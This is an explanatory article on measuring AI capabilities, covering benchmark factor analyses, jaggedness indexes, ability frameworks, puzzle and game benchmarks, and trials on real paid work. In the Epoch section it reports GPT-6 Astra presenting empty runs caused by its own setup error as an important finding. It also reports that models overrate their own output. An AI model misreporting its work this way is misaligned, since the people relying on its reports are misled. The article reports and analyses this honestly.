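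The second dimension in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's larger collection partly resembles the one in Epoch's analysis. Coding and long documents are at one end, and competition mathematics and web research by agents are at the other. Four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models. But web research is a kind of agent task, and Epoch's analysis put agent tasks at the opposite end from mathematics. The age of the tests may also play a part, since the mathematics contests date from 2026 and several of the coding tests are years older.

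Mathematics stands apart in other data too. Krakauer's small second component has coding and school arithmetic on one side, and competition mathematics and graduate-level science on the other. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), abilities in most academic subjects lie close to general ability, but college mathematics and physics are among the clearest exceptions. The second dimension varies between datasets, but a split between advanced mathematics and coding or agent work recurs. This split also fits the ECI domain scores, in which GPT-6 Astra is stronger in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

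Krakauer goes further and argues that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the negative average correlation he reports is not evidence of such a trade-off. After he removed the first component, the 10 correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 of them were negative. The first component was close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model left above average on one benchmark must be below average on another. If the five remainders add up to exactly zero and vary equally, their correlations must average −0.25. The benchmarks that stay positively correlated may still show which skills go together.

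### Why studies disagree about the number of abilities

Estimates of how many dimensions are needed to explain benchmark scores range from one to eight. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They used language models to help name the dimensions, with labels such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment".

| Study | Data | Dimensions used |
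|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 1 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks | 2 |
| Kearns | Open-weight models, 19 reasoning tasks | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | 8 |

The number of dimensions found depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding them. Maimon and colleagues kept dimensions that explained more variation than a single average task, and aimed to cover 85% of the total variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos stopped when another dimension made their predictions worse. The data also matter, because both common stopping rules gave one dimension on Zhu's leaderboard. Maimon and colleagues say they are not claiming to have found the one correct number.

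Kearns's results show that the number of major factors can depend on the statistical method. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation and correlated with model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. This gave three major factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents this as a benefit of separating size from ability, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no size adjustment produced almost the same split, so the curve seems to be responsible. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to a different set of scores, the main factor became larger.

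### Do tests of paid work measure something separate?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark of office tasks might measure skill at office work, or it might measure general ability with different questions. If it measures general ability, a buyer would learn little from it beyond what an overall index already shows.

Zhu tested this for four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional tasks, work in a computer terminal, customer service and banking. The four did not form a factor of their own after Zhu adjusted for release date. Using several factors predicted a model's score on an economic benchmark only slightly better than using a single average of its other scores. Three factors explained 81% of the variation in the economic scores, compared with 77% for the single average. The improvement disappeared with prediction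 methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

The two results are compatible, because a second dimension can be too small to pass a parallel analysis on 96 rows of data and still improve predictions a little. The extra factors also helped predict most of the other eight benchmarks, so they are not specific to paid work. For a buyer, the economic benchmarks are worth reading separately, but they mostly repeat the general ranking.

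General ability is also hard to rank precisely at the very top, so a broadly reliable ranking can still be wrong about which model comes first. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 open-weight models on six benchmarks. One general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark fitted the scores best. When the models were ranked again by estimated general ability, adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it was trained, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The problem may be less severe at the frontier, because many of the models studied are variants of one another, unlike the rival flagships of large companies.

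### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

None of this explains why the scores rise together. In Epoch AI's terms, the cause could be "deep" (a single underlying ability) or "contingent" (many abilities that developers improve separately because customers want them all).

Suppose a company's new model scores 80 in both programming and mathematics, up from 60 in both. Under the deep explanation, better general training raised both scores. Under the contingent explanation, one team collected programming exercises, another collected mathematics problems, and neither team's work raised the other's score. The scores are the same either way. If rival companies make similar investments, the correlations and the first component will be the same too.

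If the company had skipped the mathematics work, the mathematics score would still have risen under the deep explanation, but not under the other. A table of finished models cannot show which would have happened, however many models it contains.

Psychologists have faced the same problem with human test scores. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could also be correlated if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests happened to share some of them. Krakauer therefore considers *g* well established as a statistical summary but disputed as a cause.

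Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data and practice tasks for particular industries. That spending is also inconclusive, because the specialised data might improve other skills as well.

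Hardy and colleagues found another sign that developers can change abilities separately. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on a test of instruction following, after allowing for general ability, but worse on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories and other long texts. However, the tuning was not assigned at random, so the models may have differed in other ways.

The strict deep explanation is hard to reconcile with lasting differences between companies, because if there were only one ability, the leftover variation should be noise. A milder version, in which a shared ability explains most of the variation and separate investment explains the rest, fits well. The contingent explanation also fits well if every large company invests in nearly everything.

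Epoch AI proposes testing the explanations with an unusual benchmark that developers have not prepared for. Scores that followed the general dimension would support the deep explanation, while scores unrelated to it would favor the contingent one. It is hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual, since outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. Selection could also bias the test, because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention.

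Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: completing a visual pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But the pattern test with images correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmark average.

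Neither figure is conclusive, because ten models are a small sample and the tests are decades old, so similar puzzles may well have been in the training data. The correlation might also be low because the models have trouble reading images, since they generally did better when the same kind of test was given as text. However, scores on the image puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, though only across six models. Visual puzzles may therefore depend on an ability that most standard benchmarks hardly measure. A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure whether it improves at the others.

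## How model profiles compare with people's

Language models have a very different pattern of strengths from people. The best ones outscore specialists on broad tests of scientific knowledge, yet in a set of 2026 matches none of them played a real-time strategy game above beginner level. Models have quickly become better at some tasks they were known to do badly, including solving unfamiliar puzzles and improving at a game through practice. How uneven a model looks depends heavily on which people and tasks researchers use for the comparison.

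### Calculating the jaggedness index

The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues is the spread of a model's z-scores across tasks. The z-score for each task is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. Clipping extreme z-scores at a limit C, such as 3, stops a task on which nearly everyone scores zero from swamping all the others. If z̄ is the average of the clipped z-scores across N tasks, the index J is:

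J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

The worked example with two Gemini models uses these figures:

| Benchmark | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |

In mathematics, for example, the z-score for Gemini 2.5 Pro is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. That gap is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (J = 1.50) and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro (J = 0.91). It narrowed because Gemini 3 Pro improved by about 1.5 human standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics, which was already the stronger subject.

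### How the index can mislead

The two benchmarks in this example compare the models with different groups of people. The human mathematics scores come from students who had to qualify for the AIME through an earlier contest, while the human puzzle scores come from a general sample of adults. If a general sample averaged 1 question out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented figures), both Gemini models would be about eight standard deviations above average in mathematics, which clipping reduces to 3. Their indexes would rise to 2.01 and 1.26 with no change in their answers.

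Morris and colleagues allow models to be compared with either typical adults or experts. But a profile is much easier to interpret if the same kind of group took every test, and few benchmarks have scores from both groups.

Clipping causes a different problem when models are far better than people. A model that is 4 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 40 above it on another gets a 3 for both. If it were at least 3 above on every task, its index would be zero, meaning perfectly smooth. The index could fall towards zero as models improve, even if their strengths relative to people were becoming more uneven.

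Maximum scores also affect the result. A model with full marks on both benchmarks in the table would be 2.50 standard deviations above the average contestant in mathematics, but only 1.57 above the average person on the puzzles. Its index would be 0.47, so it would seem slightly jagged despite never making a mistake.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. If a tester replaced the two benchmarks with nine mathematics tests and one puzzle test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same z-score as before on each kind of test, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90. Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose tasks: by cognitive ability, by practical skill, or by what people actually use models for. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret but can be long (one European list has about 14,000). Patterns of use change. Cognitive abilities make a shorter list, but nobody has shown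 that they predict a model's performance at work.

### Scores on ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this definition precise, the paper scores models on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on decades of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a model with 100 points would qualify as AGI.

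| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

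GPT-5 got the full 10 points in two areas and none for storing long-term memories, which means learning and retaining new things. Because each ability is worth at most 10 points, the profile shows where a model falls short of an educated adult but not where it is better. For example, a model that could prove new theorems would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5.

The framework leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. It also lists abilities to check without providing a fixed set of questions, so two testers could give the same model different total scores.

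The totals are now mainly of historical interest. The project's website features the same two models, and the best models of late 2026 score more than 20 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can't be used to predict how those newer models would score on these ten abilities, because it barely covers some of them.

### Penalising weak abilities

A total of 57 could describe a model that is mediocre at everything or one that is excellent at some things and hopeless at others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that only the first deserves to be called general, because a severe weakness in memory or reasoning can hold back everything else. He proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

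M(p) = ( Σ sᵢᵖ / n )^(1/p)

Here the sᵢ are a model's scores on the n abilities. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, M(p) is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. A model with scores of 90 and 10 has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

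On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24% (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total). The size of the drop depends heavily on a technical choice. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, while replacing its zero with 1% would have given about 39%. Few memory tests could distinguish a score of one-millionth from a score of 1%.

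Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the 24% GPT-5 gets on the measure than to 58%. This is weak support, because the puzzle scores depend on how hard the puzzles are. The argument about bottlenecks is more convincing, at least for work that needs every ability at once. Even then, software around the model can sometimes make up for a weakness, for example by storing notes for a model that cannot form lasting memories.

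The ADeLe Team, whose evaluation method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, objects to these ability scores for a different reason, arguing that they are poor predictors of how a model will do on a new task. The team's method rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A model's profile shows how its success rate falls as the demand for each ability rises. The demand levels stay fixed when new models arrive, whereas a score that compares a model with other test-takers can change.

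The team tested its predictions on 15 models, the most advanced of which was OpenAI's o1. When comparing two questions from unfamiliar tasks, one that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the team correctly rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. This accuracy is useful, but the models are all much older than today's best.

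### Putting people and models on the same scale

The ADeLe Team also points out that statistical studies looking for general factors can't detect an ability that every model in the sample lacks, because it causes no differences between their scores. Models from 2025 might have seemed to differ along one dimension partly because they all shared the same weaknesses.

Adding people to the data is one way to find such weaknesses. A four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from September 2026, includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they were extra models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers needed more than one axis because no single ranking can fit both results.

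Each model or group of people has four abilities in this analysis, and each benchmark gives a different weight to each ability. The weighted sum, compared with the benchmark's difficulty, determines the expected score through an S-shaped curve like the one in the original index. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
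|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agent tasks | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading comprehension, school science | Unknown, as no frontier model had taken the most typical tests |

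Models outscore experts by a wide margin on some science tests. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%. But the analysis places every model since 2023 above every group of people on the science axis, even though the 2023 models were plainly not better scientists than the experts. The researchers think the axis mostly measures broad recall across a field, which is easier for a language model than for a chemist who specialises in one part of chemistry.

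The other results are less certain, mainly because only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six for each model or group of people. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and favoured solutions in which each model was better than its predecessor. The first assumption is questionable for abstract puzzles, since there is no obvious reason to expect a biologist to be better at them than other educated adults.

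With those assumptions, the runs produced the same axes but placed the human groups differently on them. In six of ten runs, the best models were ahead of average adults on puzzles and about level with skilled generalists on agent tasks. In the other four, the models were still behind average adults on puzzles but close to passing every human group on agent tasks. Both versions fit the scores equally well. The human groups' positions in science hardly changed, so the models' lead there is the most reliable result, although it may only be a lead in recall.

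### Solving unfamiliar puzzles

AI has since done much better on a newer set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3. The player enters a small turn-based game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The non-profit ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is fairly demanding because the baseline leaves out people who failed to complete a level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even after models could solve the games.

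Astra scored 62.7% when its scaffold kept only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the scaffold also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. People remember their earlier reasoning without special software, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with them. The lower score still matters to a customer whose software keeps only the notes.

These results make it hard to argue that the best models are generally poor at abstract puzzles. They don't directly contradict the four-axis analysis, which used older puzzles and compared the models with experts as well as ordinary adults. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not consider a near-perfect score proof of AGI.

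### Learning from practice

People usually get better at a new game by playing it. To test whether models do the same, Epoch AI built EBR-bench around the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision is only a small handicap. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. A model normally plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two results. It can take notes, which are its only reliable way to keep specific lessons from earlier games.

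*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had achieved. They kept making the same tactical mistakes, and most tried few of the available card decks. A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

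That July finding is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best. Epoch AI says Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning that the benchmark was meant to test.

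To measure learning, Epoch compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it has only two, because a model could score high by playing well from the start. The difference was zero or negative for July's models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other frontier models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

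The human data in this comparison are fairly weak. Epoch recruited 15 people through its own contacts, some of whom already knew the game, and two dropped out. It also calculated their improvement differently from the models', by comparing their first two games with their last two. Because people knew the early games would not count, they may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. If so, the real gap between the models and people is smaller than the measured one.

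People and models also differ in what they learn. A model's weights do not change during the test, so everything specific it has learned is in its notes or in summaries of earlier play. An outside audit in July concluded that the benchmark might measure continual learning but probably gave models too little help to show their full ability. Epoch kept most of the setup because it considered organising one's own notes part of the skill. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but the newer results make it doubtful that a current model would do so if testers allowed it to keep notes.

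### Weak spots in late 2026

Speed is still a problem in games that do not wait for the player. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, AI agents played 171 matches of *Brood War*, a real-time strategy game, and none played above beginner level. Astra at a high effort setting won all 18 of its matches, but only against other AI systems, and it took about 13 actions a minute. Older models often treated the game as turn-based and lost while they were still reasoning. This was one person's project, and some of the slowness may come from the software that connected the models to the game. But the result fits the ten-ability scores, in which speed did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

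Difficult strategy games also remain hard for models, even without time pressure. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) found that frontier models win over 90% of games at the card game's easiest setting but at most 20% at its hardest. Months earlier, they could barely win at all. Early results from another Epoch test, reported by Owen (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, suggest that AI cannot yet take over AI research.

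A low score alone does not show that a model is worse than people. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about professional documents. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes this as in line with the best results. Without scores from people who read such documents for a living, we can't tell whether the models are bad at the task or the questions are very hard. A 20% win rate in a game that many people would also lose is hard to interpret for the same reason.

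### Claims that do not depend on the scale

Measures such as the jaggedness index treat the size of a gap between two scores as meaningful, which Lewis disputes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Temperature has an interval scale, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat, but points on a test aren't guaranteed to represent equal gains in ability. Depending on the questions, a rise from 90% to 95% might take a much larger or much smaller improvement in ability than a rise from 40% to 60%.

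More sophisticated statistics do not solve the problem. The distances between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the S-shaped curve it assumes, and Lewis notes that straight lines fit the data about equally well. Different assumptions would change those distances but keep the models in much the same order. Even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would not necessarily measure mathematical ability.

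The objection is especially serious for the jaggedness index, which compares gaps across different tasks. One human standard deviation in mathematics may not represent the same amount of ability as one in visual puzzles. In the Gemini example, the index fell by 39% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. If we convert the z-scores to percentiles, assuming a bell curve, it fell by 63%. The index would have risen instead if the small gain in mathematics, from 13.20 to 14.25, represented more progress than the gain from 41% to 75% on the puzzles.

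The objection doesn't apply to claims about order. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than most contestants in mathematics and worse than most people on the puzzles, and stretching either scale wouldn't change that, so we can call it uneven relative to those two groups. The objection also doesn't apply to claims in natural units, such as that Astra used about half as many actions as people, as long as we don't take this to mean that Astra is twice as intelligent.

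Forecasts are less reliable because they depend on the scale used to measure ability. The four-axis analysis extended recent trends in a straight line and projected that models would reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027. On a different but equally reasonable scale, the same trend would be a curve and might give a different date. Whether models have already passed a group of people does not depend on the scale in this way.

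Lewis explains jaggedness without treating human abilities as the normal pattern. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and so do models, but the tests that people find easy are often not the ones that models find easy. Human abilities would also look uneven by a bat's standards, since people see much better than bats but are much worse at echolocation.

Dominance, meaning that one model beats its rivals on every task, also depends only on the order of the models' scores on each task. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can't affect dominance, but it can erase a model's lead on average.

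## Trials on real work

By November 2026, the best AI model matched or beat a professional on about two-fifths of a set of paid freelance projects. In the same month, no model met the standard that one research group sets for its own staff. Both findings come from trials in which people judge whole pieces of work, such as a report or an animation, rather than answers to separate questions. These trials are more realistic than most benchmarks, but they often cover few tasks or depend on one organisation's idea of good work.

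### The consulting experiment of 2023

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After the consultants did a first task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in how to use it.

About half of the consultants did 18 connected tasks that the researchers expected to suit GPT-4. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan how to sell it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 40% higher. Consultants who had done badly on the first task gained the most.

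The other half received a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The right answer depended on details in the interviews that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had training. Averaged across the two GPT-4 groups, access to the model lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

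Because the researchers assigned GPT-4 at random, the experiment is strong evidence that it caused both the gains and the losses. It is much weaker evidence of how often AI makes consultants worse at their jobs, because the loss appeared on one task, which the researchers had built to produce it.

GPT-4 was three years old when the journal version of the paper appeared in March 2026. The business case showed a limit of that model, and a current one might well solve it. The consultants in the experiment also did the work themselves and asked a chatbot for help, whereas models can now attempt a whole project alone.

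Newer experiments can compare one AI model with another instead of with no AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model a little further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

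The researchers scored the work by how quickly the script ran, so graders' tastes could not affect the result. But the pilot used only one task, which was in programming, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would help as much with writing or design.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to choose tasks that someone does regularly, test how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. The agents failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

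Epoch has since turned his trial into a regular series. For the October round, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics;
- writing short research reports;
- building interactive data tools;
- researching AI data centres;
- designing research projects.

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch scored the work against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

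*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The best models did well at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to pick up a style from examples or decide what was important. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

One of GPT-6 Astra's failures came in a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. The low limit was an ordinary technical mistake that a careful researcher would probably have noticed on seeing so many empty results. Misreading those results was more serious, because a reader who trusted the report would have been misled about the models.

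Fable 5.1 had trouble with design. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style and asked for a graphic, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. Epoch's designer produced a simple chart from the same request.

### Why 65% of the requirements is still a failure

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. If an employee had submitted this work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes.

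A simple calculation shows how far a good average can be from acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The requirements of a real task are not independent, since a model that understands the task well tends to meet many of them together. But the pattern helps explain why models can keep failing a task for some time as they improve, then start to pass it fairly suddenly.

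Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work.

Epoch was willing to act on the result, which is good evidence that the test measures something useful. But if Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The headline finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to those remaining tasks, not to everything Epoch's employees do.

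### Two models with similar benchmark scores

Epoch's next report came out on 17 November 2026. As in October, none of the six models Hong tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The result bears on whether there is a single best model, because someone choosing by the index would have had no reason to prefer either one. With so few tasks, though, luck could account for part of the gap. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and Fable's lead had a standard deviation of 20 points across them, the standard error of the average lead would be 20 / √11, or about 6 points. A 17-point lead would then be very unlikely to come from chance alone. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, and chance would be a more plausible explanation.

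A small standard error also wouldn't show whether the results apply to work outside Epoch, because the same employer chose the tasks, wrote the requirements and graded the results. An advertising agency might care less about experimental design and more about graphics, and might prefer busier charts.

Whether a model's work is good enough also depends on who would otherwise do it. On a data centre analysis task, two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not the one it expects of an employee.

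Hong found that, on research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias makes it hard for a model to check its own work, since it may not identify the changes needed.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) draws on a much wider range of work, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. That is an average of at least 25 hours and $583 per project. The median project, according to Scale AI, took about 11.5 hours and was worth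 $200, so a minority of large projects account for much of the total.

An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and must produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Unlike Epoch's rubric score, it includes no partial credit.

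The best agent managed 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models in July 2026. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, has the latest scores in this table:

| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
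| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

In a little over a year, the best result rose from 6 projects to about 99. If we treat the projects as a random sample, Fable 5.2's lead of 20 percentage points over Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The July gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 was only five projects and could easily be luck.

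The rise probably reflects a better scaffold as well as better models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety improved the scaffold by giving each model a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that acted as a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back until it approved it or the money ran out. The testers added this agent because agents tended to overrate their own work.

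In July, the testers also set different spending limits, $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text. They wanted most projects to finish before reaching the limit, so this was a reasonable way to measure ability, but it did not compare the models at equal cost. Anthropic's models ran in Anthropic's coding software and OpenAI's models ran in OpenAI's, so each score reflects both the model and its software.

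### Why people still do the grading

Paying people to inspect hundreds of projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. The judge opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models was close to the human evaluators' figure of 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

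| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could help researchers see which model is ahead, but not how much work AI can do to a professional standard.

The researchers say this is because checking a project properly takes many of the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which AI agents still do badly.

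Human evaluators also make mistakes, and they can disagree about what a client would accept. Comparing a model's work with a professional's is easier than judging its quality on its own, but the automation rate then depends on how good the freelancer was, because better work is harder to match.

### Long projects are not always harder for AI

Researchers sometimes describe a model's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. This works best if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is roughly true in programming. But the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded on the long freelance projects about as often as on the short ones, and perhaps slightly more often.

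The July models couldn't transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game, though these jobs may not take a skilled person long. The same models could finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. This is direct evidence, from paid work rather than puzzles, that models are uneven relative to people. It also means that an employer cannot safely assume AI will manage the jobs that people do quickly.

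The projects leave out much ordinary work. Each is self-contained, with its instructions and files provided at the start, whereas many employees spend much of their time finding out what a client wants or waiting for information from a colleague. An agent that completes 41.3% of these projects might complete a much smaller share of the tasks in an office job.

### From simple errors to taste and judgement

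Ethan Mollick, who helped to run the 2023 consulting experiment, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and described his trial of it on 9 November 2026 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defined AGI as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, concluded that the model almost qualified, and called it "Jagged AGI". He thought its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple mistakes or invented facts.

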